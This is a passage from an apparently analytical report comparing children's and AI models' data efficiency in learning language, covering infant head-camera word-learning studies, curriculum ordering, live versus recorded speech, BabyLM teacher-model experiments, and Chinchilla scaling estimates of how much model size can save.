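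Filtering makes the training data less like a child's experience, because a toddler has no one who already knows the words to remove irrelevant talk. The filter also adds knowledge from outside the recordings, as model-written text does in the BabyLM challenge.

Even with this help, the model learned few words. After further training on worked examples of the test tasks, it scored above 90 percent at matching pictures by orientation or fine detail. On picture vocabulary, which involved choosing which of four pictures matched a word, it scored 32.4 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, 91.8 for adults and 95 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On a similar word test it had not practiced, it did about as well as guessing.

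In another experiment, the developers replaced the parents' speech with descriptions of the video written by GPT-4o. These should match the pictures far better than the parents' speech, yet the vocabulary score rose only to 34.3 percent. The original speech had already passed the filters, which left less room for improvement. Still, the result suggests that something other than mismatched speech limited the model's score.

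### Better vision, more words

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, separates learning to see from learning words. It used 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children. The researchers trained contrastive models with pretrained vision networks that stayed fixed while the models learned words. Some of these networks had learned from about 1.7 billion web images, others only from BabyView.

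The test used the 60 photographed objects on which Vong and Lake's models had scored between 28 and 37 percent. The model scored 81.6 percent with the largest web-trained vision network. Models with vision learned from BabyView did better than chance once they had enough data, but scored far below those with web-trained vision at every amount of data. The web-trained networks also did better on frames from children's own video, so their advantage doesn't come only from having seen similar photographs.

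Both kinds of vision network could sort the clean test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but they differed in how useful they were for learning words from real scenes, where a cup may be half hidden behind a cereal box. Copying details of the human eye doesn't necessarily help. Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025), in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, trained a vision network on Sam's video by hiding the parts of the picture that fall on the eyes' blind spots. For learning words, this worked about as well as hiding random parts.

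Frank and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini model which utterances referred to something visible. It picked out about 10 percent, although a comparison with human judgments suggests that the true share is nearer 16. Training the best model on only the utterances Gemini picked raised its score from 81.6 to 88.8 percent. Removing them from the full collection made the model much worse, while removing an equal number of comparable but unrelated utterances slightly improved it. Nearly all the information useful for learning the names of objects was in a small part of the speech.

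The speech that didn't match the pictures was still of some use. Frank and colleagues compared how strongly the model related different nouns with adults' judgments, and the correlation was higher when the model trained on all the speech than when it trained on only the matching tenth. The correlation was higher still for a simple program that learned only from which words occur together, without pictures (0.45, against 0.31 for the model with pictures). Talk about absent cows can teach a child that cows go with farms and milk, even if it may teach little about what a cow looks like.

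These results qualify the prediction that more infant video won't help. Models with good vision scored steadily higher as the hours increased, and it made little difference whether the recordings came from one child or many. More data also helped models whose vision was learned from infant video, but far less. A developer who wants a model to learn words as a child does should therefore improve its vision before collecting more recordings. The Zero-shot World Model learns much more about motion and depth from the same video, but these studies did not test whether its kind of vision makes words easier to learn.

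### Why children do better

Children have more data than the models, since even Frank and colleagues' collection covers only about seven months of waking life. But a difference in the amount of data doesn't fit the way children learn. According to parents' reports, one-year-olds know few of the words in the test, although they have been awake for longer than the collection lasts. Their knowledge then grows very quickly during the second year, while the models start learning names from much less experience and improve more gradually.

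Hour for hour, a model with web-trained vision is ahead of a one-year-old at naming objects, but the child later overtakes it. The child's late start may be partly an illusion, since infants may understand words before their parents notice. Frank and colleagues suggest that children's memory, attention, vision and understanding of other people all improve alongside their vocabulary. A model whose vision and learning procedure stay fixed cannot speed up in this way. This supports forecasters who think current methods lack something important, but it also suggests that copying an adult brain's learning rule might not be enough.

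Prior knowledge is another possible explanation. Children tend to assume that a new word names a whole object, and that things of the same shape share a name. These assumptions would rule out many wrong guesses about what "cup" means, including the handle, the color and the table underneath. The web-trained vision networks may provide something similar, since they already represent objects in a way that generalizes across examples. Frank and colleagues leave open whether children inherit this ability or learn it, possibly along with their first words.

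Rowland and others who study children would emphasize a social explanation. A toddler who notices where a parent is looking or pointing can ignore everything else in the room. Frank and colleagues cite studies in which toddlers who were more sensitive to such cues learned words faster. The models get little of this information. A pointing finger may appear in a frame, but nothing marks it as important, and a single frame cannot show a parent's gaze moving from the child to a cup. Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing and shared attention among the things the models are likely missing, along with memory over longer periods and the effects of the child's own actions.

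The experiment with the matching tenth of the speech gives a rough idea of how much such cues might help. A learner who knew which utterances referred to something visible could ignore 90 percent of what it heard and learn object names slightly better than it would from all of it. The models with BabyView-trained vision also improved when they trained only on matching speech, but not enough to make up for their poorer vision. Gaze and pointing could help more than this filter did, because they also show which of the visible things the speaker means, and the filter did not.

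## Whether the order of experience matters

Teachers usually begin with simple material, and a child's early experience may also progress from simple to complex, without anyone planning it. A baby sees a few faces up close long before exploring a crowded kitchen. According to one hypothesis, this order helps explain how children learn from so little data. Training a model on examples in a chosen order, usually from simple to complex, is called curriculum learning. If the hypothesis is right, developers could reduce the amount of data a model needs just by reordering the examples they already have.

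Two other features of childhood are easily confused with the order of examples. A child's senses, memory and body change, which affects what the child can take in. A child also lives through each day only once, so new learning must not erase old learning. A model could have any of these three features without the others, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

### Starting small

The best-known case for starting simple is the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Elman invented a small language with sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls" and trained a network to predict each next word. Choosing between "see" and "sees" requires keeping track of which noun the verb belongs to. Networks trained on the full language from the outset failed. One typical error was "the boys who the girl chase see the dog", where "see" correctly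 agrees with "boys" but "chase" should be "chases" to agree with "girl".

Elman then divided the training into five phases. The first used 10,000 simple sentences, and each later phase replaced another quarter of them with complex ones, until all 10,000 were complex. This time the network learned the language and could handle new sentences.

Elman did not think children learn this way, because they hear complex sentences from the beginning. In a second simulation, he therefore trained the network on the full language throughout and limited its memory instead. At first he erased its record of the preceding words after every three or four words, then after every four or five, and so on until there was no limit. The network succeeded again, although the first phase took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five.

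Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce the benefit of starting with simple sentences. They used six versions of a similar language, most of which had rules about meaning, such as that only people can walk a dog. For each version, they trained 20 networks on simple sentences first and 20 on the full mixture from the start, with the same number of passes. Starting with simple sentences did not improve results in any version, and overall it made them worse. It was particularly harmful in the version without rules about meaning, which was the most like Elman's.

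Rohde and Plaut concluded that such networks learn simple patterns before complex ones on their own, so nobody needs to sort the sentences for them. Their networks also had a full memory from the start, so a limited memory isn't necessary either. The two studies used different training settings; for example, the initial connections in Rohde and Plaut's networks could be 1,000 times as strong as in Elman's. Elman had also tried various settings, but a benefit that disappears in a better-tuned network is weak evidence about children.

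Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, argued that if some sentences are predictably more common than others, a learner can treat the absence of an expected sentence as evidence against it. They concluded that a well-known mathematical proof does not apply under this condition. The proof seems to show that nobody could learn a language like English from correct sentences alone without inborn constraints.

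### What infants see first

The order of what children see is well documented. *From faces to hands* (Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith, 2016) analyzed 143 hours of head-camera video from 34 children between one month and two years old. Faces were common early on and hands later, and at every age the hands were mostly touching objects. *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith, 2015) found that faces were in view for 15 minutes of every waking hour for the youngest infants and 5 minutes for the oldest, who were nearly a year old.

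*The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning* (Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2018) traces this change to the infant's body. A newborn mostly sees what adults put in front of it, often their own faces. A crawling baby sees the floor and has to stop and sit up to see anyone. Once children can handle objects, they turn them around and see them from many sides.

Infants also see the same few things over and over. Two or three people account for more than 80 percent of the faces in young infants' video. At meals, infants of 8 to 10 months constantly see spoons, bottles and bowls, but rarely jugs or salad tongs. The names of the most common objects are among the first nouns children typically learn. Smith and colleagues suggest that familiar things may make it easier to pick out unfamiliar ones in a cluttered scene.

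Current models do not obviously benefit from so much repetition. Orhan and Lake's network learned roughly as much from one photograph in a varied set as from 25 frames of Sam's video. But toddlers' views have some advantages. *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which images from toddlers' head cameras trained a network to recognize objects better than images from adults in the same surroundings. Toddlers hold things close, so the objects looked larger and were easier to separate from the background.

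The shift from faces to hands may be less simple than the early studies suggested. In *Non-Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years*, Nikolov and D'Souza (2026) recorded 29 children at play with a camera that covered about three times as much of the scene vertically as earlier cameras did. In the middle of the picture, faces became much rarer during early infancy but slightly more common again after the first year. Near the top, which earlier cameras would largely have missed, faces became more common and then rarer during the second year. Toddlers may therefore see more faces than the earlier counts implied, at least during play.

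### Infant video in and out of order

Sheybani and colleagues tested whether this natural order helps a model learn. They used about 40 hours of video from infants in each of three age groups (2 to 4, 6 to 8, and 10 to 12 months). The models received short clips with most of each picture hidden and learned to fill in the missing parts. Training had three stages of equal length. Some models saw video from the youngest infants first and the oldest last, and others saw it in the reverse order. A third group of models got a random mixture of ages at every stage, and a fourth began with video from adults' head cameras.

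One test used YouTube clips of 101 activities, such as cycling and playing the flute. The table shows how often a clip and the one the model treated as most similar to it showed the same activity. An untrained model scored 10.7 percent.

| Order of the training video | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest to oldest | 19.3% | 22.3% | 24.2% |
| Random mixture of ages | 12.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |
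| Adults, then the two older infant groups | 12.3% | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| Oldest to youngest | 10.7% | 10.6% | 20.8% |

The first and last rows used video from the same three age groups, so the final difference of 3.4 percentage points comes from the order. The natural order beat the random mixture, which is closer to ordinary training, by only 1.4 points. On a test of simple actions with everyday objects, the differences were 4.1 and 1.1 points.

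When trained in reverse order, the model showed no detectable improvement on this test in the first two stages and improved only when it reached the youngest infants' video. Sheybani and colleagues attribute this to the simple, slowly changing view of a baby who cannot yet move around. According to Indiana University, where the team works, the view in the first months often consists of faces, ceilings and other large, still things. *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants*, which used video from ten infants aged 3 to 13 weeks, similarly found few edges, pointing in few directions. Twelve basic patterns of moving edges were enough to capture 95 percent of the variation in small patches of the youngest group's video, compared with 33 for the oldest group's.

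To test this explanation, the researchers selected frames with equally few edges from every age group, or replaced the moving clips with single frames. Either change greatly reduced the difference between the natural and reversed orders. The infants' age therefore seems to matter mainly because it determines how simple the pictures are, and a developer could choose simple pictures without recording infants.

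The benefit also depends on how the model learns. It was smaller for two other kinds of model, and it shrank with longer training. With AdamW, a standard method of adjusting the parameters of large models, models trained in the natural and reversed orders ended up recognizing toys about equally well. As in Elman's simulations, order mattered most when the learner could otherwise barely start learning. Developers of large models have other ways to get learning started.

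### The changing learner

The most striking evidence that timing matters comes from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Smith and colleagues describe people who had their cataracts removed at four to six months old. Many of their visual abilities developed normally, but they never became fully sensitive to the exact arrangement of the features in a face, an ability that usually emerges only in later childhood. The researchers estimate that an infant sees about 270 hours of faces in the first three months. A lifetime of seeing faces afterward does not make up for missing those hours.

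The usual explanation is that the brain is easiest to change during a limited period. Another possibility, which Smith and colleagues raise, is that by the time a baby can see clearly after surgery, it may be too active and too interested in other things to get the same long, close views of faces. The brain might still be able to learn, but the baby would no longer get the right data. To fix a similar problem in a machine, engineers would have to change how the model learns as training proceeds if changing plasticity is what matters, but they could simply supply the missing pictures later if the data are what matters.

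The cataract studies show that losing early experience can do lasting harm to a particular skill, but not that getting experience in the right order reduces the total amount a child needs.

### Sorting text by difficulty

Language is a more direct test for forecasters, since the data gap is usually measured in words. Children's linguistic input may have a natural order, because the sentences they hear become more complex as they grow, according to research that Bazin and colleagues cite. To imitate this, entrants in the BabyLM challenge have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how deeply phrases are nested. Bazin and colleagues report that none of these methods consistently improved scores.

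One possible reason is that different things are difficult for people and for models. A long sentence of familiar words may be easier for a model to predict than a short one full of rare names. Some entrants in 2025 therefore measured how much different examples influenced the model's predictions early in training and ordered the text accordingly. Bazin and colleagues say that such methods had a substantial effect on learning, though they may not resemble anything in a child's mind. A child cannot look through years of future conversation to choose the most useful sentence to hear next.

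The effect has not yet greatly reduced the amount of text models need. The 2025 winners in both main tracks used a related technique, hiding words less often once the model could predict them easily, but the winner of the larger track did not beat the organizers' GPT-BERT. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that several entrants still tried curriculum learning in a similar competition limited to 102 million Chinese words.

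### Learning from each day once

Developers usually shuffle their training data, partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting, but a child has to learn from a continuous stream. Jiang and colleagues measured how much a continuous stream handicaps a model learning words from Sam's head-camera video. They used the four-picture test from the CVCL study, on which guessing scores 25 percent.

A standard model that went through the recordings once, in order, scored 27.5 percent and so had learned almost nothing. Storing past material and returning to each item about six times raised the score to 36.4 percent. BabyCL, which also groups the video into events of about three minutes and learns from frames without speech, scored 43.4 percent with a similar amount of training. The standard model scored 57.3 percent after up to 400 passes through shuffled data. BabyCL recovered a little over half of what the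 standard model lost by going through the recordings only once, in order.

BabyCL needs a large memory to do this. In the main experiments, it could store up to 60 percent of the video. With room for only 12 percent, its best score fell from 45.0 to 38.5 percent, only a point above the best score of the simpler method with replay. People also remember and revisit experiences, but they don't keep a recording of more than half of what they see.

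In this experiment, chronological order was an obstacle the system had to overcome. The Zero-shot World Model, by contrast, learned about equally well from one child's video in age order and in random order. Neither result rules out a benefit from the earliest months, because Sam's recordings began at six months and the other child's at nine, after the slow, simple period that helped Sheybani and colleagues' models most.

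### How much data a good order could save

Of these experiments, only the one by Sheybani and colleagues supports even a rough estimate of how much data the natural order saves. After one stage of training, on only the youngest infants' video, a model scored 19.3 percent on the YouTube test. A model trained on the random mixture would have needed about 2.4 stages to reach that score, if it improved steadily between the second and third. If each stage counts as the same amount of video, that is about 2.4 times as much video. By the end of the second stage, the saving fell to a factor of about 1.5. Even compared with the reversed order, the worst one tested, the natural order never saved more than a factor of about three.

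Elman's networks never learned the full language without help, which makes his result look more dramatic. Rohde and Plaut's networks learned a similar language without help, so the failure of Elman's networks cannot serve as a baseline for measuring savings.

A 2.4-fold reduction in data would shrink a 1,000-fold gap to about 400-fold, and the 330,000-fold gap between Llama 3 and an average five-year-old to about 140,000-fold. Knoche's argument allows for several modest causes that multiply, but explaining a 1,000-fold gap would take eight independent reductions of this size. Order could matter more for common grammar, where the best small models need only about three times as much text as a five-year-old hears. Entrants have tried hardest to find a better order there, but sorting the text by hand has so far brought no reliable gain.

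## Whether acting and conversing speed up learning

Every model so far has learned from material that somebody else wrote or recorded. A child can also move and see what changes, choose what to look at or ask about next, and get an answer from another person. Rowland's framework treats these abilities as parts of one process, but a machine could have any of them without the others.

### Moving and being moved

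The best-known experiment on movement used kittens. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020, *Rediscovering Richard Held*). One kitten in each pair walked around. The other could not walk, but a mechanism moved it whenever the first kitten moved, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep drop on the other. Only the kittens that had walked treated the two sides differently.

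In a later experiment, kittens walked with one eye open and rode with only the other open. They passed the test when using the eye that had been open while they walked but failed it when using the other, so a general reluctance to move cannot fully explain the failure.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the carousel result. One team suspected that the passive kittens had been bored. It gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others make a go-cart move by lifting their heads. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to judge depth without walking, while less attentive kittens with similar exposure to light did not. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports another objection, that the passive kittens may have seen as well as the active ones but never learned to connect what they saw with their own leg movements.

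Experiments on people have had similarly mixed results. Held's team gave adults prisms that shifted their view sideways. People who moved their own hands learned to correct for the shift, but people whose hands an experimenter moved did not. Walking also helped people adjust, but riding in a wheelchair did not, even when they steered it. Several other teams, however, found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. Movement probably helps most with learning to control that same movement. This matters for robots, but these experiments are weak evidence that a body would help a model learn grammar or algebra.

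### Choosing what to learn

In theory, choosing one's own examples could save far more data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that a learner's error can fall exponentially with the number of examples if they are well chosen, but only as a power law if they are chosen indiscriminately. Under the Chinchilla formula, each halving of the error due to limited data takes about 12 times as much text. If error falls exponentially, each halving takes the same number of additional examples.

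According to the essay, children probably don't choose nearly this well. They may watch the same YouTube video hundreds of times, and when they explore a game or a computer, they seem to act largely at random. An adult who thought about what to try next would learn much faster.

Rewatching a video isn't necessarily a waste, because a toddler may notice something new each time. GPT-BERT likewise learned a lot of grammar from hundreds of passes over the same text. But a child who benefits from the hundredth viewing is good at learning more from old data, which is a different skill from choosing new data.

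Children make many of their choices within seconds, by turning toward something or picking it up. Eye-tracking research found that a model that follows toddlers' gaze learns more about objects. Similarly, *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) cites experiments in which young birds learned songs that they played to themselves by pressing a key. Controlling when they heard a song may have kept the birds attentive, but they did not have to work out which song would teach them the most. So there is some evidence that control helps a learner pay attention, but little evidence that children choose especially informative examples.

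### A live speaker and a recording

Kuhl and colleagues ran the classic experiment on learning from another person. At six months, infants can distinguish speech sounds from any language, but by their first birthday they are much worse at distinguishing foreign ones. The researchers tested whether a little exposure to Mandarin could reverse this decline in nine-month-old Americans from English-speaking homes.

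The infants came to 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. In each session, a Mandarin speaker read from children's books for 10 minutes and played with toys for 15, often making eye contact and using the infants' names. A control group had the same sessions in English. Two more groups got the Mandarin sessions as professional recordings of the same speakers, one with picture and sound and the other with sound only.

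Afterward, the infants heard a repeating Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to a similar one. They had learned that a mechanical toy would light up or move after a change, so an infant who heard the difference would turn to look for the toy. An infant who was guessing would score 50 percent on average.

| Group | Infants tested | Mandarin syllables heard | Attention (1 to 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
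| Live Mandarin | 10 | 33,120 | 3.5 | 65.7% |
| Live English | 11 | 0 | 3.6 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin video | 15 | 49,866 | 2.8 | no better than live English |
| Mandarin sound only | 13 | 49,866 | 1.5 | no better than live English |

The infants who watched or listened to recordings heard 50 percent more Mandarin than those with a live speaker, but showed no sign of learning from it. The live group still did well when tested up to 12 days after the last session.

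As with the kittens, attention could explain the difference, because infants paid less attention to the recordings. However, infants who watched the video paid much more attention than those who only heard the sound, and did no better. The groups were also small, and a live speaker differs from a recording in many ways, including being physically present and able to follow the infant's gaze and respond.

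Infants can learn some other things without interacting with a live person. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes a study in which infants became better at telling apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. In another study, one-year-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD that played at home while their parents went about their day. Infants may therefore need a live person only to learn speech, or only to learn speech sounds from as little as five hours of natural conversation.

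### Whether the speaker has to respond

*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment with nine-month-olds that tested whether a response matters by keeping the speaker's behavior the same and changing only its timing. Some mothers answered their infants' babbling as it happened, with either a drawn-out vowel or a word. Other infants heard recorded responses that were out of step with their babbling. Only the infants who got well-timed answers changed their babbling to resemble what they heard.

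Video calls also let researchers separate the effect of a teacher's responses from the effect of having the teacher in the room. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes a study that tested whether two-year-olds could learn invented verbs, such as "meeping" for an unfamiliar turning action. An experimenter taught some of the children in person and others by video call. The rest watched a recording of a call with another child, so the experimenter was not responding to them. The children learned the verbs in person and by video call, but not from the recording.

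In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) got a different result with 176 children aged two or two and a half. A speaker put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a clear bin, looked into the bucket and said, "Here's a modi!" To learn the word, a child had to work out that it named the hidden object. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and either responded to the child or followed a fixed script.

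Both age groups learned the word from a responsive speaker in the room, and the older children also learned it from an unresponsive one. Neither group learned it from video, even when the speaker responded to them. In an earlier study, two-year-olds followed a speaker's directions over live video about as well as in person, but only after five minutes of conversation and games with her. The children in the 2018 study had no such introduction, and the researchers collected the data before video calls were common. Responsiveness over video may therefore help only once a child has learned that a person on a screen can respond.

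Children seem to need less of this help as they get older. *Look Who's Talking NOW!* describes research in which 21-month-olds, as a group, learned new words only from parentese, the high-pitched, drawn-out speech that adults use with babies. By 27 months, children could learn from ordinary speech. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* reports that preschoolers learned equally well from a live reader, a video call and a recording that imitated conversation. If conversation mostly helps beginners, it can't explain much of the difference between an adult's education and a model's training.

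### Conversation and vocabulary at home

Studies of everyday life also link responsive parenting with larger vocabularies in children. For example, *Verbs in Mothers' Input to Six-Month-Olds* examined how closely mothers timed their verbs to what they or their infants were doing. This timing predicted how many verbs the children said at 24 months. Verbs that came more than two seconds before or after the action were associated with smaller vocabularies. Kuhl and colleagues cite other research in which infants who more often followed an adult's gaze understood more words later.

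These findings are correlational. As with the amount of speech children hear, the child's own sociability or shared genes could explain the link. The babbling and video experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided which children got a response, but these experiments measured learning of only a few sounds or words, over minutes or weeks.

One objection is that Tsimane children grow up speaking their language even though adults rarely address them when they are young. In contrast, *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* points to deaf parents who tried and failed to teach their hearing children spoken English through television. The two cases are compatible if children need some interaction but not a lot. Adults do sometimes talk with Tsimane children, and other children may answer them when adults don't. On this account, hours of daily conversation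 with a parent don't explain why children need so little data, although a few well-timed replies might still be important.

### Language models with a teacher

The BabyLM challenge added an interaction track in 2025. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) invited entrants to build models that learn from a teacher, and teachers that adapt their material to the student. The teacher was another language model, with at most 8 billion parameters. It could grade the student's writing, correct it or write new examples, but could not reveal its parameters or the probabilities it gave to words. The student could receive at most 100 million words from outside, including the teacher's, and write up to 100 million of its own.

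In the organizers' own entry, a small GPT-2 model learned from a teacher model's corrections. The student was given the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation. The teacher, a version of Llama, then revised the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student was trained first on the revised text and then to favor the teacher's version over its own.

The winning entry, *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), used grades instead. After ordinary training, the student wrote 331,200 stories, all beginning with "Once upon a time". The teacher gave each story 0 to 3 points for readability, coherence and creativity, and reinforcement learning made the student more likely to produce highly rated writing.

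The table uses results from Charpentier and colleagues to compare these entries with models that learned only from text. The human-likeness score measures, among other things, how well a model predicts people's reading times and the endings they give invented words.

| Model | Language tests | Human-likeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text only | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 with teacher's corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
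| GPT-2 with teacher's grades (winner) | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| Best GPT-BERT, text only | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

Feedback slightly improved the average score but not the language scores. Changing the model's design helped far more than adding a teacher. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining.

Mayer Martins and colleagues nevertheless found that a student model trained on 90 million words, followed by 1 million words of interactive training, wrote better stories than one trained on 500 million words. They conclude that a million words of interaction were worth 410 million words of ordinary training. But the training text was only 90 million words long, so the additional 410 million were repeats. The feedback saved about four and a half more passes over the same text, reducing computation more than data.

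The saving also applies only to storytelling, as judged by the same teacher that had given the grades. The student's scores on most other tests barely changed, although its score for tracking objects between boxes rose from 30.3 to 33.1 percent. A student that had read only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but the teacher still scored them close to zero. Such feedback helps only after a model can do the task a little, as Patel argues about reinforcement learning in general.

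### Learning from dialogue

Conversation may have to come earlier in training. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of real exchanges between children and the people around them, keeping three turns together so that the model could learn how replies follow from questions. It scored 56 percent on the grammar test BLiMP, against 72 for a baseline model, but it was better at telling a child's real reply from a random one (64 percent against 58).

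The researchers then tried two kinds of further training. In one, the model learned directly from pairs of suitable and random replies, which raised its score on the dialogue test to 68 percent. In the other, the model wrote its own replies and received a reward when, for example, a reply resembled a teacher's answer or got a high grade from another model. All four versions of the reward lowered the dialogue score. Neither kind of training improved the model's grammar score by more than a fraction of a point.

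Earlier attempts that Padovani and colleagues review had similar results. One model had to summarize a passage well enough for another model to answer a question about it, and a second learned to avoid sentences that would make a parent ask for clarification. Training changed how both models wrote, but neither clearly improved on grammar tests. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025), a teacher model helped a student model trained on 100 million words to write more grammatical and connected replies. Models thus tend to get better at whatever the teacher rewards, without learning language more efficiently overall.

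The most encouraging result comes from *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024), which introduced the teacher at the start of training. The student, a GPT-2 model with random parameters, received the first five tokens of a sentence and tried to finish it. An already trained teacher of the same design finished the same sentence as a demonstration. Another model estimated how far into training a typical model would be when it produced text of that quality, and the reward was higher the further this estimate was ahead of the student's actual stage. One training step in four worked this way, and the rest were ordinary next-word prediction.

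Ma and colleagues measured how soon the model learned to predict common words. They counted a word as learned when the model's prediction error on it had fallen by a certain fraction of the maximum possible drop. The table converts their results for the BabyLM text into training steps.

| Training | Steps to 50% of the fall | Average for thresholds from 50% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 870 | 1,500 |
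| Text and the student's own attempts | 790 | 1,600 |
| Text and the teacher's demonstrations | 400 | 1,400 |
| Text, attempts and demonstrations | 130 | 890 |

The model reached the halfway point about seven times as fast when it had both attempts and demonstrations. Attempts alone hardly helped, which suggests that practice works best when the learner can compare its own sentence with a good one. Averaged over the stricter thresholds, the speedup was only 1.7 times, so most of the benefit came early.

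These savings are measured in steps rather than words. Each step with the teacher includes text written by both models, and the teacher had itself trained for 100,000 steps. A psychologist can reasonably leave out the teacher's training, because estimates of a baby's input don't include the language its mother heard as a child. But a developer who has no trained model to start from has to count the teacher's training too.

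### Robots and other skills

If acting teaches general lessons about the world, training a model to control a robot should also make it better at other tasks. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that this has not happened. Its example is Gato, a DeepMind model from 2022 that could control a robot arm, play video games and describe pictures. According to the essay, training on robot data has shown "zero transfer to other tasks", while robots have benefited from models pretrained on text and images.

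This counts against the idea that robot data are unusually rich, but Gato is a poor test of learning by acting. It learned to imitate recordings of other programs and people, so it was closer to the kitten that was carried than to the one that walked. A fairer test would let a model act and learn from the consequences, then measure whether it needs less text to learn language or reasoning.

### Showing an effect and measuring a saving

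Most of these experiments give two groups similar amounts of experience and compare their scores. This can show that interaction helps, but not how much data it saves. If D(s) is the amount of data needed to reach score s, the saving is

D(s) without interaction / D(s) with interaction

The infants with a live Mandarin speaker scored 9 points higher than the control group. Suppose infants can also learn from video, but too slowly for the experiment to detect. The video group would need about twice as much Mandarin to catch up if each doubling of the video raised their score by 9 points, but 512 times as much (nine doublings) if each raised it by 1 point. The experiment cannot distinguish between these cases. It suggests only that the saving is more than 1.5, because the video group had already heard 1.5 times as much Mandarin without catching up. If no amount of video would work, a live speaker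 is necessary for learning and the saving has no finite value.

In the same study, after five hours of Mandarin, the American infants did about as well as infants of similar age in Taiwan, who had heard it all their lives. This large difference in exposure doesn't measure the value of interaction, because the Taiwanese infants also learned from live people. Infants may simply reach that level quickly and then improve slowly.

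To measure how much experience interaction saves children, researchers would have to vary the amount of experience as well as its kind. They could randomly assign infants to a live speaker, a responsive video call or a recording of another infant's call, and give different groups 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48 sessions. They could then plot a learning curve for each condition and compare how many sessions infants needed to reach the same score. They would also need to record attention and test more than one pair of sounds. Even so, such a study could only detect fairly small savings, because measuring a hundredfold saving relative to five hours of live speech would require some infants to watch 500 hours of video.

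Models can get much more experience. In a simulated home, one model could move about, handle objects and ask a teacher questions. A second model of the same design would, like the carried kitten, get this experience without acting, from a recording of everything the first one saw, did and heard. A third would get an equal amount of experience that nobody had chosen for it, including speech that does not respond to anything it does. Researchers would train each model on many amounts of data, count every word from the teacher, and test all three on grammar, reasoning and unfamiliar physical tasks.

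Comparing the first model with the third would show how much data interaction saves in total. The second model would show whether the learner has to act for itself. If it learned as much as the first, developers would need to collect good interactive experience only once and could then train other models on the recording. If it did much worse, developers would have to pay for every new model to spend its own time with a teacher or in a simulated world.

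## How quickly machine learning is becoming more data-efficient

Changing the order of the data, or adding a teacher, has so far done little to reduce the amount of text developers need. Researchers have had more success with larger models, repeated text and text generated by models. To judge whether the data gap will close soon, a forecaster needs to know how much data these methods save, what they cost, and whether the savings are growing.

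### The most that size can save

Patel estimates that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. This estimate is based on the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) describes the experiments behind the formula, in which more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

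The limit follows from how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 6ND calculations, so a model that is 1 percent larger has to make do with about 1 percent less text. The larger size lowers the size term, A/N^α, by about α percent of its value. The loss of text raises the data term, B/D^β, by about β percent. At the best division, these changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

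The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, which is the ratio behind Patel's figure. Removing the size term altogether saves data by at most a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is the 8.5 that Patel rounds to ten.

Those exponents were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding in the published paper had made the fit worse. The corrected exponents lower the limit to 7.1.

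A more serious problem is that the formula treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it is off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. They get a better fit by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The expression for the largest saving stays the same, because k changes neither the best division of computation nor the condition for equal error. But the fitted exponents change a lot. The table applies the expression to several fits.

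| Training runs and formula | α | β | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 |
| Farseer project, original formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 |
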